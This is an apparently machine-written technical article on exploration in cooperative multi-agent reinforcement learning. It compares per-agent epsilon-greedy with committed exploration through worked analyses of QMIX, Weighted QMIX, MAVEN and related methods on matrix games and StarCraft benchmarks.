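# Epsilon-greedy exploration and committed exploration in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

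## Cooperative learning and the two ways to explore

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents act in a game or simulator, receive a number after each step, and come to prefer the actions that led to higher numbers. To find those actions, they have to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that does not look best from what they have learned so far. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the usual method, each agent occasionally takes a random action, independently of its teammates and of its own previous step. In committed exploration, the whole team follows one unfamiliar plan for many steps.

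*Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small game in which the choice between the two ways to explore matters. Two agents, separated by a wall, move on an 11-by-12 grid. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Each agent has its own goal square. The team gets a reward of 10 if both agents arrive on the same step and a penalty if only one does. Over most of the grid, the agents can't see each other. Random movement will eventually bring an agent to its goal, but it will seldom bring both there on the same step, so the team usually gets a penalty when an agent reaches its goal this way.

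### The task as a model

Researchers describe such tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines a Dec-POMDP as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a set of observations with the probability of each, a horizon (the number of steps until the episode ends) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agents act simultaneously, and their actions together form the joint action. The reward depends on the state and the joint action, and is the same for every agent. Each agent sees only its own observations, so it acts on its history, which is what it has seen and done in the episode. In the grid game, the state is the position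 of both agents, but an agent's history usually includes only its own positions and not the other agent's.

If each of n agents has k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions. The grid game has 5² = 25. *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse with 12 robots that each have 6 actions, which makes 2,176,782,336 joint actions at every step.

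The methods in question learn Q-values. A Q-value is the estimated total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here h is the history, a the action, r the reward that followed, and h′ the history one step later. The maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In large tasks a neural network replaces the table of estimates and is trained to reduce the square of this difference. It learns from random batches of past experience stored in a replay buffer.

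This update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next, so an agent can take poor actions while it gathers data and still learn the value of acting well. Each update carries a reward back only one step, so a reward at the end of a long plan needs many updates to affect the values at the plan's beginning. That process cannot start until the team has collected the reward at least once.

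### One value for the team, one for each agent

Treating the whole team as a single learner fails because the number of joint actions, kⁿ, grows exponentially with the number of agents, as in the warehouse example. It would also require collecting every agent's observations in one place. Alternatively, each agent can run Q-learning alone, treating its teammates as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too.

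Most work takes a middle course, centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training usually happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can read the full state and every agent's history. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato says that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and takes it to cover any information or coordination during learning that the agents lack when they act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls CTDE the dominant paradigm for cooperative tasks.

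Value factorisation is the main way to apply CTDE to Q-values. The algorithm gives each agent an individual Q-value, Q₁ to Qₙ, and builds the team's value, Q_tot, out of them. Training compares Q_tot with the shared reward, and the correction flows back into the individual parts. For this to be of use, the agents' separate best actions must together form the team's best joint action. This is the individual-global-max (IGM) condition:

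argmax Q_tot = (argmax Q₁, …, argmax Qₙ)

When this condition holds, each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others, and computing the maximum in the learning update requires n searches over k actions each instead of one search over kⁿ joint actions.

VDN (value decomposition networks) satisfies the IGM condition by summing the agents' individual Q-values, so Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a full account of QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the individual values. The network is constrained to be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's Q-value never lowers Q_tot. This constraint guarantees IGM. Starting from any joint action, switching agent 1 to the action it rates highest cannot lower Q_tot, and neither can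 doing the same for each remaining agent in turn. The resulting joint action consists of every agent's individual best, so no other joint action has a higher Q_tot.

QMIX enforces the rule by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, produce those weights from the full state. The state can therefore affect the team's value in any way, but an increase in an agent's individual value can never lower the team's value. After training, the agents run without the mixing network.

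Rashid and colleagues showed the benefit of this extra freedom with a two-step game. Agent 1's first move selects one of two payoff tables, and then both agents choose A or B. The safe table gives a reward of 7 for every pair of choices. The other gives 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if they choose differently, and 8 if both choose B. Both methods were trained on purely random actions, so every outcome occurred often and only the form of the value function could make a difference. VDN cannot fit the second table because it sums the agents' values, which forces the two matching pairs to have the same total value as the two mixed pairs. Here those totals are 8 and 2. VDN estimated the value of the best pair at 6.51, so it chose the safe table and its reward of 7. QMIX estimated the value at 8.00 and chose the second table. However, QMIX cannot correctly represent a table in which one agent's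 best action depends on what another does at the same step.

### Epsilon-greedy, and where it struggles

Under epsilon-greedy, each agent takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε and picks one of its k actions at random with probability ε. Annealing lowers ε during training. Rashid and colleagues lower it linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps and then hold it constant. If episodes last 100 steps, ε reaches 0.05 after 500 episodes, and from then on the agents act almost entirely on what they have learned.

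Per-agent epsilon-greedy exploration became the default partly because it needs only one random number per agent per step and no extra model to train. Each agent uses only its own Q-values, so the method suits a team that must act without a central controller. Q-learning can also learn from data that includes random actions. Rashid and colleagues call the per-agent version an implementation detail that QMIX does not require, and they list better exploration as future work.

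Suppose both agents in the grid game stand one step from their goals, ε has fallen to 0.05, and each currently rates staying put as best. An agent steps onto its goal with probability 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01. Both do so once in 10,000 tries, and exactly one does so 198 times in 10,000. With a penalty of 2, the size Zheng and colleagues used in their main test, stepping onto its goal earns an agent 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.88 on average, so it learns to stay away. At the start of training, when ε = 1, the same step earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = +0.4 on average. But agents that move at random are rarely next to their goals at the same time, so they seldom get to try the step while its average reward is positive.

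Sparse and deceptive rewards make exploration even harder. A sparse reward comes only when the agents have completed the task, or a large part of it. In Schäfer's example, a maze's exit lies behind a locked door, and an agent that picks up the key but fails to reach the exit gets no sign that the key was useful. A deceptive reward is easy to find and draws learners away from something better, as the safe 7 does in the two-step game. A team playing at random earns only 2.5 on average from the risky table, even though that table contains an 8. Q-learning is less easily misled than a method that averages over the team's actions, because its update uses the value of the best next action, but this helps only after the agents have tried playing B together and only if their value function can represent the result.

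### Committed exploration and two ways to get it

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, describe committed exploration as exploratory actions performed over extended time steps in a coordinated manner. The exploration has to last, so that a step towards somewhere new is followed by another in the same direction, whereas under epsilon-greedy the agent most likely returns to its greedy action on the next step. The agents also have to deviate together. In the grid game, a committed team would decide at the start to try arriving together and spend the whole episode on it. The attempt might still fail, but it would not depend on the agents' random draws happening to coincide.

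One of the two main approaches to committed exploration gives the team a shared latent variable, a value the algorithm draws to select a way of behaving. All the agents' Q-values depend on it, so a new draw changes what every agent does until the next draw. MAVEN draws one value per episode.

The other approach adds an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching situations that are new or poorly understood. The target in the learning update becomes the task's reward plus the weighted bonus plus the value of the best next action. This produces commitment indirectly. Once agents have reached an unfamiliar situation, the update carries the bonus back step by step along the path that led there, until that path is rated best. The agents then follow it without needing a series of lucky random choices, and epsilon-greedy exploration can continue at the same time. The choice of what earns the bonus matters,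 because a bonus for each agent's private discoveries gives the team no reason to coordinate. EMC, the method for which Zheng and colleagues designed the grid game, bases its bonus on errors in predicting the agents' individual Q-values.

### The StarCraft benchmark

Researchers have tested most of these methods on SMAC, a benchmark introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). It consists of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on the learning side is one agent, which sees to a distance of 9 and shoots to a distance of 6. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent can stop, move in four directions or attack a particular enemy within range, so its number of actions grows with the number of enemies, from 7 up to 70. In the battle of 27 Marines against 30, each agent has 36 actions, counting attacks on enemies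 out of range, and the team has about 10⁴² joint actions.

The measure is the test win rate. Every 10,000 steps Samvelyan and colleagues paused training and ran 32 battles with exploration switched off; running out of time counted as a loss. They sorted the scenarios into five Easy, four Hard and five Super Hard according to how well the algorithms of the day performed. On the Easy ones QMIX won at least 97% of its battles. The Super Hard ones looked like this at the end of training, in the median results of Rashid and colleagues:

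| Scenario | Learning team | Enemy | VDN wins | QMIX wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 1% | 69% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 0% | 49% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 0% | 3% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 2% | 2% |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 0% | 1% |

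Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that exploration was the bottleneck in many of these. The table alone is not enough to confirm this, because VDN and QMIX explored in the same epsilon-greedy way, yet a different value function raised the win rate on MMM2 from 1% to 69%. The difficulty labels are also based on 2019 scores, which give little indication of why a scenario is difficult. Exploration is most plausibly the bottleneck on the corridor map, where the six Zealots have to block a narrow passage together before the Zerglings surround them. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a version with randomised units and positions, classes corridor as a "micro-trick" scenario, one that requires a specific strategy.

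SMAC's default reward is dense. A team receives reward for each point of damage it deals, and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a further 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The environment then scales the total so that the most a team can earn in a scenario is 20 (*Shapley Machine*, 2025). Random shots that hit something therefore earn a little reward immediately, which suits epsilon-greedy well. However, a team can also earn a large reward without winning. On the corridor map, a team that kills twenty Zerglings and then loses has collected 200 points for the kills before scaling, as much as the bonus for victory, plus the reward for damage. A habit of charging in and trading blows could earn enough there to keep a team from ever learning to hold the passage.

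Samvelyan and colleagues also supplied a sparse reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but encouraged everyone to use the default dense reward so that results would be comparable. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies the dense reward by noting that learning from wins and losses alone was prohibitively hard in most of the scenarios.

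## A payoff table on which QMIX learns the wrong joint action

Mahajan and colleagues isolated one cause of failure using a single-step game with two agents. Each agent picks A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and the team receives the payoff in the table below. The numbers in brackets are the values QMIX learned from data in which every joint action was equally common.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
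|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 10.4 (6.08) | 0 (6.08) | 10 (8.95) |
| Agent 1 picks B | 0 (6.00) | 10 (5.99) | 10 (8.87) |
| Agent 1 picks C | 10 (8.99) | 10 (8.99) | 10 (11.87) |

QMIX rates (C, C) highest, so the agents earn 10. It values (A, A), the only joint action that pays 10.4, at 6.08.

QMIX cannot represent this table. If agent 2 picks A, agent 1's best action is A, followed by C and then B. If agent 2 picks B, A is agent 1's worst action. The monotonicity constraint allows agent 1 only one ranking for both cases. Mahajan and colleagues call a payoff nonmonotonic if two different choices by an agent's teammates leave no ranking of its actions that fits both. Ties fit any order, so the column in which agent 2 picks C causes no conflict.

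Such payoffs are common outside toy games. In an example from *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), two agents each look after one of two redundant components and choose whether to repair it. If one working component is enough, each agent should do the opposite of its teammate.

QMIX can get many values wrong in a nonmonotonic payoff table and still choose the best joint action, as long as it gives that action the highest estimated value.

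### Relative overgeneralisation

Part of the difficulty would arise without QMIX, because an agent that judges its actions by their average results will settle on C. An agent that picks A gets 10.4 if its teammate also picks A, 0 if its teammate picks B and 10 if its teammate picks C. Against a teammate that chooses at random, A therefore earns 6.8 on average, while B earns 6.67 and C earns 10. This effect, in which teammates' random actions make a good action look bad, is called relative overgeneralisation. *Optimistic ϵ-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case as one where the team's reward drops steeply if any single agent departs from the best joint action.

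Action A's payoff is 0.4 higher than C's when the teammate picks A and 10 lower when the teammate picks B, so A is the better choice only if the teammate picks A more than 25 times as often as B. An epsilon-greedy teammate that favours C picks A and B equally often, whatever ε is. One that favours A picks A with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and B with probability ε/3, so the ratio is above 25 when ε is below 1/9.

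When agents choose independently, VDN's best-fitting sum of individual values ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff. A VDN team that already favours A will therefore keep favouring it at low ε. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) proves a general result of this kind, that with additive factorisation and a small enough ε, a team that comes close to the best policy converges to it. But training usually starts at ε = 1, when C has the higher average, and once both agents favour C, lowering ε does not switch them to A.

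### Why the best monotonic fit puts C on top

QMIX is more flexible than a sum, so the averages do not determine what it will learn. If every joint action is equally common, which Mahajan and colleagues call uniform visitation, training QMIX means searching for the monotonic table of values with the smallest total squared error. Their first theorem compares two monotonic tables.

If each agent ranks A lowest, QMIX's value for (A, A) cannot exceed its values for (A, B) and (B, A), which both have a payoff of 0. The least-squares fit gives all three the same value, (10.4 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3.47. The other six joint actions can have their correct value of 10. The total squared error is 72.1.

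Suppose instead that each agent ranks A highest and C lowest. The fit can then give (A, A) its correct value of 10.4, but it must value (A, B) and (B, A), whose payoff is 0, at least as highly as joint actions whose payoff is 10. The best compromise gives all eight remaining joint actions the value 60/8 = 7.5, and the error is 6 × 2.5² + 2 × 7.5² = 150. This is more than twice the error of the fit in which A is lowest, so QMIX learns that fit and the agents pick C.

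The general version has n agents with k actions each. One joint action pays R + δ, b joint actions pay 0, and the remaining a pay R. With three actions per agent, b equals n. The fit with A lowest has an error of b(R + δ)²/(b + 1), and the fit with A highest has an error of abR²/(a + b). QMIX therefore misses the best joint action whenever

δ ≤ R [ √( a(b + 1) / (a + b) ) − 1 ]

For the two-agent game, a = 6, b = 2 and R = 10, so the limit is 5, and QMIX would not choose (A, A) even if its payoff were 15. For five agents with three actions each, a = 237 and b = 5, so the limit is about 1.4R. With R = 10, QMIX would choose a payoff of 10 over one of 24.

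The proof leaves out some possible fits, but its conclusion still holds for the 10.4 game. If each agent ranks C first, A second and B last, the joint actions (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) share the value 3.33, the rest are almost exactly right, and the error is 66.8. If each agent ranks A first, C second and B last, the error is 120. For two agents, the failure covers a wider range of advantages than the theorem implies. When all rankings are allowed, the best fit fails to select (A, A) at every advantage up to about 8.4.

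The trained network that produced the learned values in the table did not find the best monotonic fit. Its total squared error is about 116, roughly the same as that of the best additive fit (115), so it made almost no use of QMIX's ability to represent non-additive functions, which VDN lacks. It also valued (C, C) at 11.87, compared with 10.1 in the best monotonic fit.

### Whether more exploration makes it worse

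A single learning agent that is stuck on a poor choice can usually escape by exploring more. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this does not work for a QMIX team, and that with a fixed training budget a higher ε makes the team less likely to learn the best joint action. They base this on a second theorem, about epsilon-greedy data. Its proof gives QMIX favourable conditions: a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the best joint action, and the other joint actions split the remaining ε equally. Comparing the same two fits, they conclude that QMIX fails whenever

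δ ≤ R [ √( a ( εb / ((1 − ε)(a + b)) + 1 ) ) − 1 ]

The theorem itself uses ε/2 in place of ε, to allow for chance variation in the data, and attaches a probability to the result.

There is an algebra mistake in this formula. In the two-agent game, all nine joint actions are equally common when ε = 8/9, so the limit should be the 0.5R of the first theorem. The formula gives 3.2R. Redoing the derivation shows that a division by (a + b) is missing under the root:

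δ ≤ R [ √( (a / (a + b)) ( εb / ((1 − ε)(a + b)) + 1 ) ) − 1 ]

The mistake matters most at the low values of ε used in practice. At ε = 0.05, the printed formula implies that QMIX would miss a payoff of 24 even though 95% of its data came from that joint action. With the correction, a team of two agents with three actions each fails only when ε exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). For a payoff of 10.4, ε has to exceed about 0.64.

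The corrected limit still rises with ε, but the formula no longer predicts failure at ordinary exploration rates. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, and a rise in that bound does not prove that failure becomes more likely.

The proof leaves out the ranking with C first, A second and B last. Under the theorem's assumptions about the data, this ranking fits the 10.4 game better than any ranking with A on top, at every ε above zero. It only requires overrating a few payoffs of 10 by at most 0.4, whereas putting A on top requires overrating the two payoffs of 0 by much more. An exact QMIX fit would therefore fail to select (A, A) however much the team explores.

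Real epsilon-greedy data is not spread so evenly. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact probability of a joint action in which m of the n agents pick their favourite:

(1 − ε + ε/k)ᵐ (ε/k)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

If both agents favour A, they very rarely both deviate from it. For small ε, the best fit that ranks A highest has an error of about 33ε², and the best fit that ranks C highest has an error of about 11ε² + 0.11ε. A stays highest only while ε is below about 0.005. If both agents favour C, the best fit ranks C highest at every ε.

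Exploration can hurt after all, though not for the reason in the proof. If a QMIX team had found the joint action with payoff 10.4 and its network fitted the data exactly, the team would stop choosing that action at the usual final ε of 0.05, whereas a VDN team would keep choosing it because its fit is cruder.

### Weighted QMIX: caring less about poor joint actions

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) attribute this failure to the equal weight QMIX gives all joint actions. The agents only need the best joint action to have the highest estimated value, so errors on the others should count for less. Weighted QMIX multiplies each squared error by 1 for promising joint actions and by a smaller number α for the rest. The central version gives weight 1 only to the best joint action, while the optimistic version gives it to every joint action that QMIX currently underestimates.

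This requires a reliable estimate of each joint action's value. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second network, Q̂*, that has no monotonicity constraint. In the learning update, the monotonic network selects the next joint action and Q̂* estimates its value. After training, the agents act without the second network.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, for both versions, some α above zero gives the best joint action the highest value. In the 10.4 game, their argument requires an α below about 0.00016. They also overlook ties. With central weighting, the best fit gives (A, A) and (C, C) the same value, close to 10.4. Each agent still rates C above A, because C yields 10 against a teammate's B and A yields 0, so the agents pick C for every α. Tao and colleagues found a different payoff table on which central weighting also fails to recover the best joint action for every α. Optimistic weighting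 does rank A highest in the 10.4 game, but only if α is below about 0.002. In practice, Rashid and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.75, and performance dropped considerably when α was too low.

Rashid and colleagues give their own example, another one-step game in which the team earns 8 if both agents pick A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. They say the best monotonic fit values (A, A) at −12, so the agents avoid it. That fit has a total squared error of 20² = 400. But a fit that values (A, A) at 8 and the other eight joint actions at −6 is also monotonic, and its error is 8 × 6² = 288. If all joint actions are equally common, an exact QMIX fit therefore correctly picks (A, A).

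When Zhang and colleagues trained QMIX on this game, it valued (A, A) at −7.76 and chose one of the joint actions that pay 0. Its values are close to a fit with an error of 320, in which (A, A) and the four joint actions where only one agent plays A all have the value −8. Both versions of Weighted QMIX earned the maximum payoff of 8 in the same experiment.

Both versions of Weighted QMIX also solved a longer task, a predator-prey game with eight agents. Capturing a prey takes two agents, and the team loses 2 points whenever one tries alone. QMIX never learned a policy with a positive reward in this game. Neither the weights nor Q̂* was enough without the other.

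The StarCraft results are more mixed. On two of the easier maps, Rashid and colleagues lowered ε over 1 million steps instead of the usual 50,000, and Weighted QMIX clearly beat QMIX. A map with 24 agents gave a similar result. These results fit the idea that exploratory data harms QMIX. On the corridor map, however, only QMIX with the longer exploration schedule won any battles. Weighted QMIX improved there after a change to the architecture of Q̂*.

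### Optimistic epsilon-greedy: choosing better random actions

Zhang and colleagues keep the monotonic value function but change which random actions the agents take. Each agent has an additional network that estimates how good an action can be, rather than how good it is on average. In the idealised version, the estimate rises when a result is better than expected and does not change when a result is worse, so it approaches the best result the action can produce. In practice, worse results also lower the estimate, but they are given less weight. Because the team receives only a shared reward, training compares the sum of the agents' estimates with that reward.

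An exploring agent draws an action with probability proportional to e^f, where f is the optimistic estimate. In the game with payoffs 8, −12 and 0, the ideal estimates are 4 for A and 0 for B and C, so an exploring agent picks A about 96% of the time, compared with 33% under uniform exploration. QMIX with this kind of exploration valued (A, A) at 7.8 and every other joint action at about −6.3, which is almost exactly the fit with an error of 288. The mixing network was still monotonic, and the learning target in a one-step game is just the reward, so the improvement must come from the better exploration.

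The advantage shrinks when the best joint action is only slightly better than the alternatives. In the 10.4 game, the ideal estimates are 5.2 for A and 5.0 for B and C. An exploring agent would pick A about 38% of the time and B about 31% of the time, far below the ratio of 25 to 1 needed for A to be worthwhile on average. Zhang and colleagues prove only that their method picks the best action at least as often as uniform random choice. They also report instability early in training, before the optimistic networks have converged.

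### QMIX without the constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui et al., AAAI 2026) drops the monotonicity constraint and lets the mixing network combine the individual Q-values in any way. The network can then represent every payoff table, but it no longer guarantees the IGM condition. Infinitely many sets of individual values allow a perfect fit, and many of them lead the agents to the wrong choice. When the data comes from uniformly random actions, QMIX fails with or without the constraint.

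Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the results were much better. In one of their games, (A, A) has a payoff of 12, (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) have a payoff of 0, and every other joint action has a payoff of 10. This game is close to the 10.4 game, except that (B, B) now has a payoff of 0 and the advantage of (A, A) is 2. The unconstrained network learned every payoff correctly to one decimal place, and both agents' values were highest for A, at about 6 compared with about 2 for C. Standard QMIX estimated the payoff of (A, A) as 0.1 and chose (C, C).

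Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. They argue that, when agents act almost greedily, any perfect fit with the wrong individual choices is an unstable saddle point, so training moves away from it. This cannot be correct as printed. Training minimises a sum of squares, which is never negative and is zero at a perfect fit, so each of these points is a minimum rather than a saddle point. Their theory also covers only one-step games and replaces epsilon-greedy with a smooth approximation.

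The matrix-game results do not depend on the theorem. They suggest that something in near-greedy training favours the right solutions, although the proof does not establish what it is. In larger tests on StarCraft and simulated football, the unconstrained method beat QMIX, but Hu and colleagues had also added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so those tests do not isolate the effect of removing the constraint. Their preliminary experiments bear more directly on the claim that exploration hurts. More exploration did not improve standard QMIX but consistently improved the unconstrained version.

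### How much is representation and how much is exploration

Uniform data can separate the two causes. If the learner sees every joint action equally often and the best possible fit still favours the wrong one, more exploration cannot help. This happens in the 10.4 game, so the failure there is one of representation. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, the best monotonic fit favours the right joint action. The failure there comes from which data the agents collect and where training ends up, and optimistic exploration was enough to fix it.

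QPLEX, a factorisation method with no restriction of this kind, can represent any joint action values, but it did no better than QMIX in the predator-prey game. Tao and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on stable points. A joint action is a stable point if a team that currently favours it will still favour it after refitting its values. They show that QPLEX can have several stable points that are not the best joint action, so the joint action the team settles on depends on where it starts.

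Their own remedy is to fit the values in several rounds. After each round, the algorithm subtracts the payoff of the joint action just chosen from every payoff and sets negative results to zero. If the first round of the 10.4 game ends at (C, C), the new table has 0.4 at (A, A) and 0 everywhere else, which QMIX can represent exactly. But the agents must still have tried (A, A) often enough to learn that its payoff exceeds 10.

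With three actions each and only one step, the agents easily find (A, A) by chance. At ε = 1 they pick it in one try out of nine on average. The game therefore cannot test the other half of the argument for committed exploration, which concerns rewards that agents reach only by choosing correctly together many times in a row.

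## A ten-step game: why independent random actions miss long joint plans

Mahajan and colleagues designed the m-step matrix game to test plans that need many correct joint actions in a row, and ran it with m = 10. Two agents each choose A or B at every step, and a reward of zero ends the episode.

- **Step 1.** If both choose A, the team enters one branch of the game. If both choose B, it enters the other. If they differ, they get nothing and the episode ends.
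- **Steps 2 to 9.** The agents have to repeat the joint action that brought them into the branch. Anything else pays zero.
- **Step 10.** The two branches end in different states. On the B branch the total return cannot exceed 10. On the A branch the agents can now switch together to B, which brings the total to 13, or m + 3 in general.

These totals are consistent with a reward of 1 per step, except that the final switch earns 4. Each agent observes the step number and the last joint action, so it always knows which branch it is on.

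The first choice is deceptive because both branches give rewards from the start, and the A branch's advantage appears only at the tenth step, if both agents switch actions there. A team that learns to repeat its actions on the B branch reliably collects 10. The first step's payoff is also nonmonotonic, since each agent's best action depends on its teammate's. Once both agents favour B, an agent that tries A alone gets zero and ends the episode.

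Over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, QMIX settled at a return of 10 and MAVEN reached 13.

### What a longer schedule would change

Mahajan and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over only 100 steps. Random play usually ends an episode after one or two steps, so the agents explored for a few dozen episodes before they became almost greedy.

Suppose they have learned by then, from the rewards at steps 2 to 9, to repeat their last joint action on either branch. A team that favours the A branch finds the 13 if both agents deviate at step 10 and neither deviates earlier. With two actions, an agent deviates from its greedy action with probability ε/2, so the chance per episode is (ε/2)²(1 − ε/2)¹⁸. A team that favours the B branch must also deviate jointly at step 1, which lowers the chance to (ε/2)⁴(1 − ε/2)¹⁶.

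| ε | Chance of finding the 13 from the A branch | Chance from the B branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 0.05 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The agents play about 10,000 episodes in 100,000 steps. At ε = 0.01, a team on the A branch would discover the final switch by chance in about one run in five, and a team on the B branch would almost never discover it. The 100-step schedule therefore made QMIX very likely to fail, whatever its value function could represent.

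The table also shows why simply exploring more does not solve the problem. Fully random agents almost never reach step 10, and nearly greedy agents reach it but don't deviate there together. At the best ε, the team makes on average as many deviations per episode as the discovery requires, which is two from the A branch (ε = 0.2) and four from the B branch (ε = 0.4).

Annealing passes through these middle values, and a slower schedule keeps ε there for longer. If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, a team that favours the A branch can expect to find the 13 about seven times, and a team that favours the B branch about 0.4 times. Over a million steps, they could expect to find it about 140 and 8 times. A longer schedule would help a great deal, but at 50,000 steps the outcome would still depend on which branch the team came to favour early.

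Tao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a one-step game in which the team earns 10 if both agents cooperate, −2 if only one does and 0 otherwise. The best joint action is a stable point for QMIX at every ε, but poor joint actions also become stable as ε approaches zero. They therefore recommend slower annealing, and they compared annealing over 50,000 steps, annealing over 1 million steps and holding ε at 1. Holding ε at 1 makes sense in a one-step game because the agents always reach the decision, but in the ten-step game agents acting at random would almost never reach it.

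### Retests of the game

Two later groups ran the game with other schedules, and neither reproduced MAVEN's success. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL*, found that MAVEN's released code did not match the game in its paper. In the code, the end of the B branch gives a lower average reward than in the paper, which makes the optimum easier to learn. If Mahajan and colleagues used that code, MAVEN reached 13 on the easier game.

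Xu and colleagues corrected the game and retested QMIX, MAVEN and several other methods, with ε annealed to 0.05 over 50,000 steps. Most of them settled at 10. QPLEX found the best plan occasionally, and only their own method, DAVE, learned it reliably. DAVE gives each agent a separate policy network that searches for the best joint action, so it does not need the IGM condition. During training it also raises the probability of rarely tried joint actions. Without this exploration term, DAVE did much worse but still beat the other methods. Both the value function and the exploration therefore seem to matter here.

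Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), a group that included MAVEN's lead author, also used the game in *UneVEn*. Their method trains on many variations of the reward function at once and explores using the behaviour that solves the easier ones. It had reached the optimum after 35,000 steps, while the other methods, including MAVEN, rarely did.

We can learn little about long schedules from that experiment, though. Gupta and colleagues state that all their experiments annealed ε over 250,000 or 500,000 steps. With either schedule, ε would still have been above 0.86 when training on this game stopped, and even a team that knew the best plan would have completed it less than once in 30,000 episodes. The 35,000 training steps contain only about 20,000 episodes of such play. It is hard to see how any method could have learned the plan that way, so Gupta and colleagues probably used a shorter schedule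 for this game.

### The calculation for other teams and plans

Suppose that the joint action a team needs is not the current greedy choice for any of its n agents. With k actions each, all of them pick it by chance with probability

(ε/k)ⁿ

per step. For ε = 0.05, three actions and two agents, this is 1 in 3,600. A third agent makes it 1 in 216,000. If two agents need two such joint actions in a row, the chance is 1 in 13 million. Every additional agent and every additional step multiplies the cost again, so team size and plan length enter the exponent together.

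Even fully random play is unlikely to find a long joint plan. Two agents with three actions each have nine joint actions per step, so they carry out a particular ten-step joint plan with probability 9⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. In Mahajan and colleagues' game, each agent has only two actions, so the probability is 4⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in a million.

Random actions also disrupt plans that the team has already learned. In the StarCraft battle with 27 Marines, only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25% of steps at ε = 0.05 pass without any agent drawing a random action. The team gets through ten steps without a random draw about once in a million attempts. Lowering ε to protect such a plan makes joint discoveries rarer. At ε = 0.005, the team would get through ten steps undisturbed about a quarter of the time, but two particular agents with three actions each would need 360,000 steps on average before both drew the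 required non-greedy actions in the same step.

These figures are for a task in which any mistake means failure, and most tasks are less strict. A team seldom loses a battle because one Marine briefly shoots at the wrong enemy, and QMIX won 49% of its test battles on that map after training with ε annealed to 0.05. Many different joint plans may also succeed, which raises the chance of finding one. If each part of a long plan earns a reward that the alternatives do not, the agents can learn one step, make it the greedy choice, and explore from there instead of having to find the whole plan at once.

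### One plan for the whole team and the whole episode

Committed exploration replaces many random draws with one. Suppose the algorithm draws a number from 1 to 16 at the start of each episode, sends it to every agent, and trains the agents' Q-values to depend on it. Each number then selects a joint plan. If one of the 16 numbers selects the right plan, the team attempts that plan with probability 1/16 in each episode, regardless of the number of agents or steps. The team has a 96% chance of trying the plan at least once in 50 episodes.

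This only works if the team shares the number and keeps it for the episode. If each of the two agents drew its own number, both would draw the right one with probability 1/256, and for n agents the probability would be 16⁻ⁿ. If the team shared its number but drew a new one at every step, and only one number prescribed the right actions, the probability of drawing it ten times in a row would be about 1 in a trillion.

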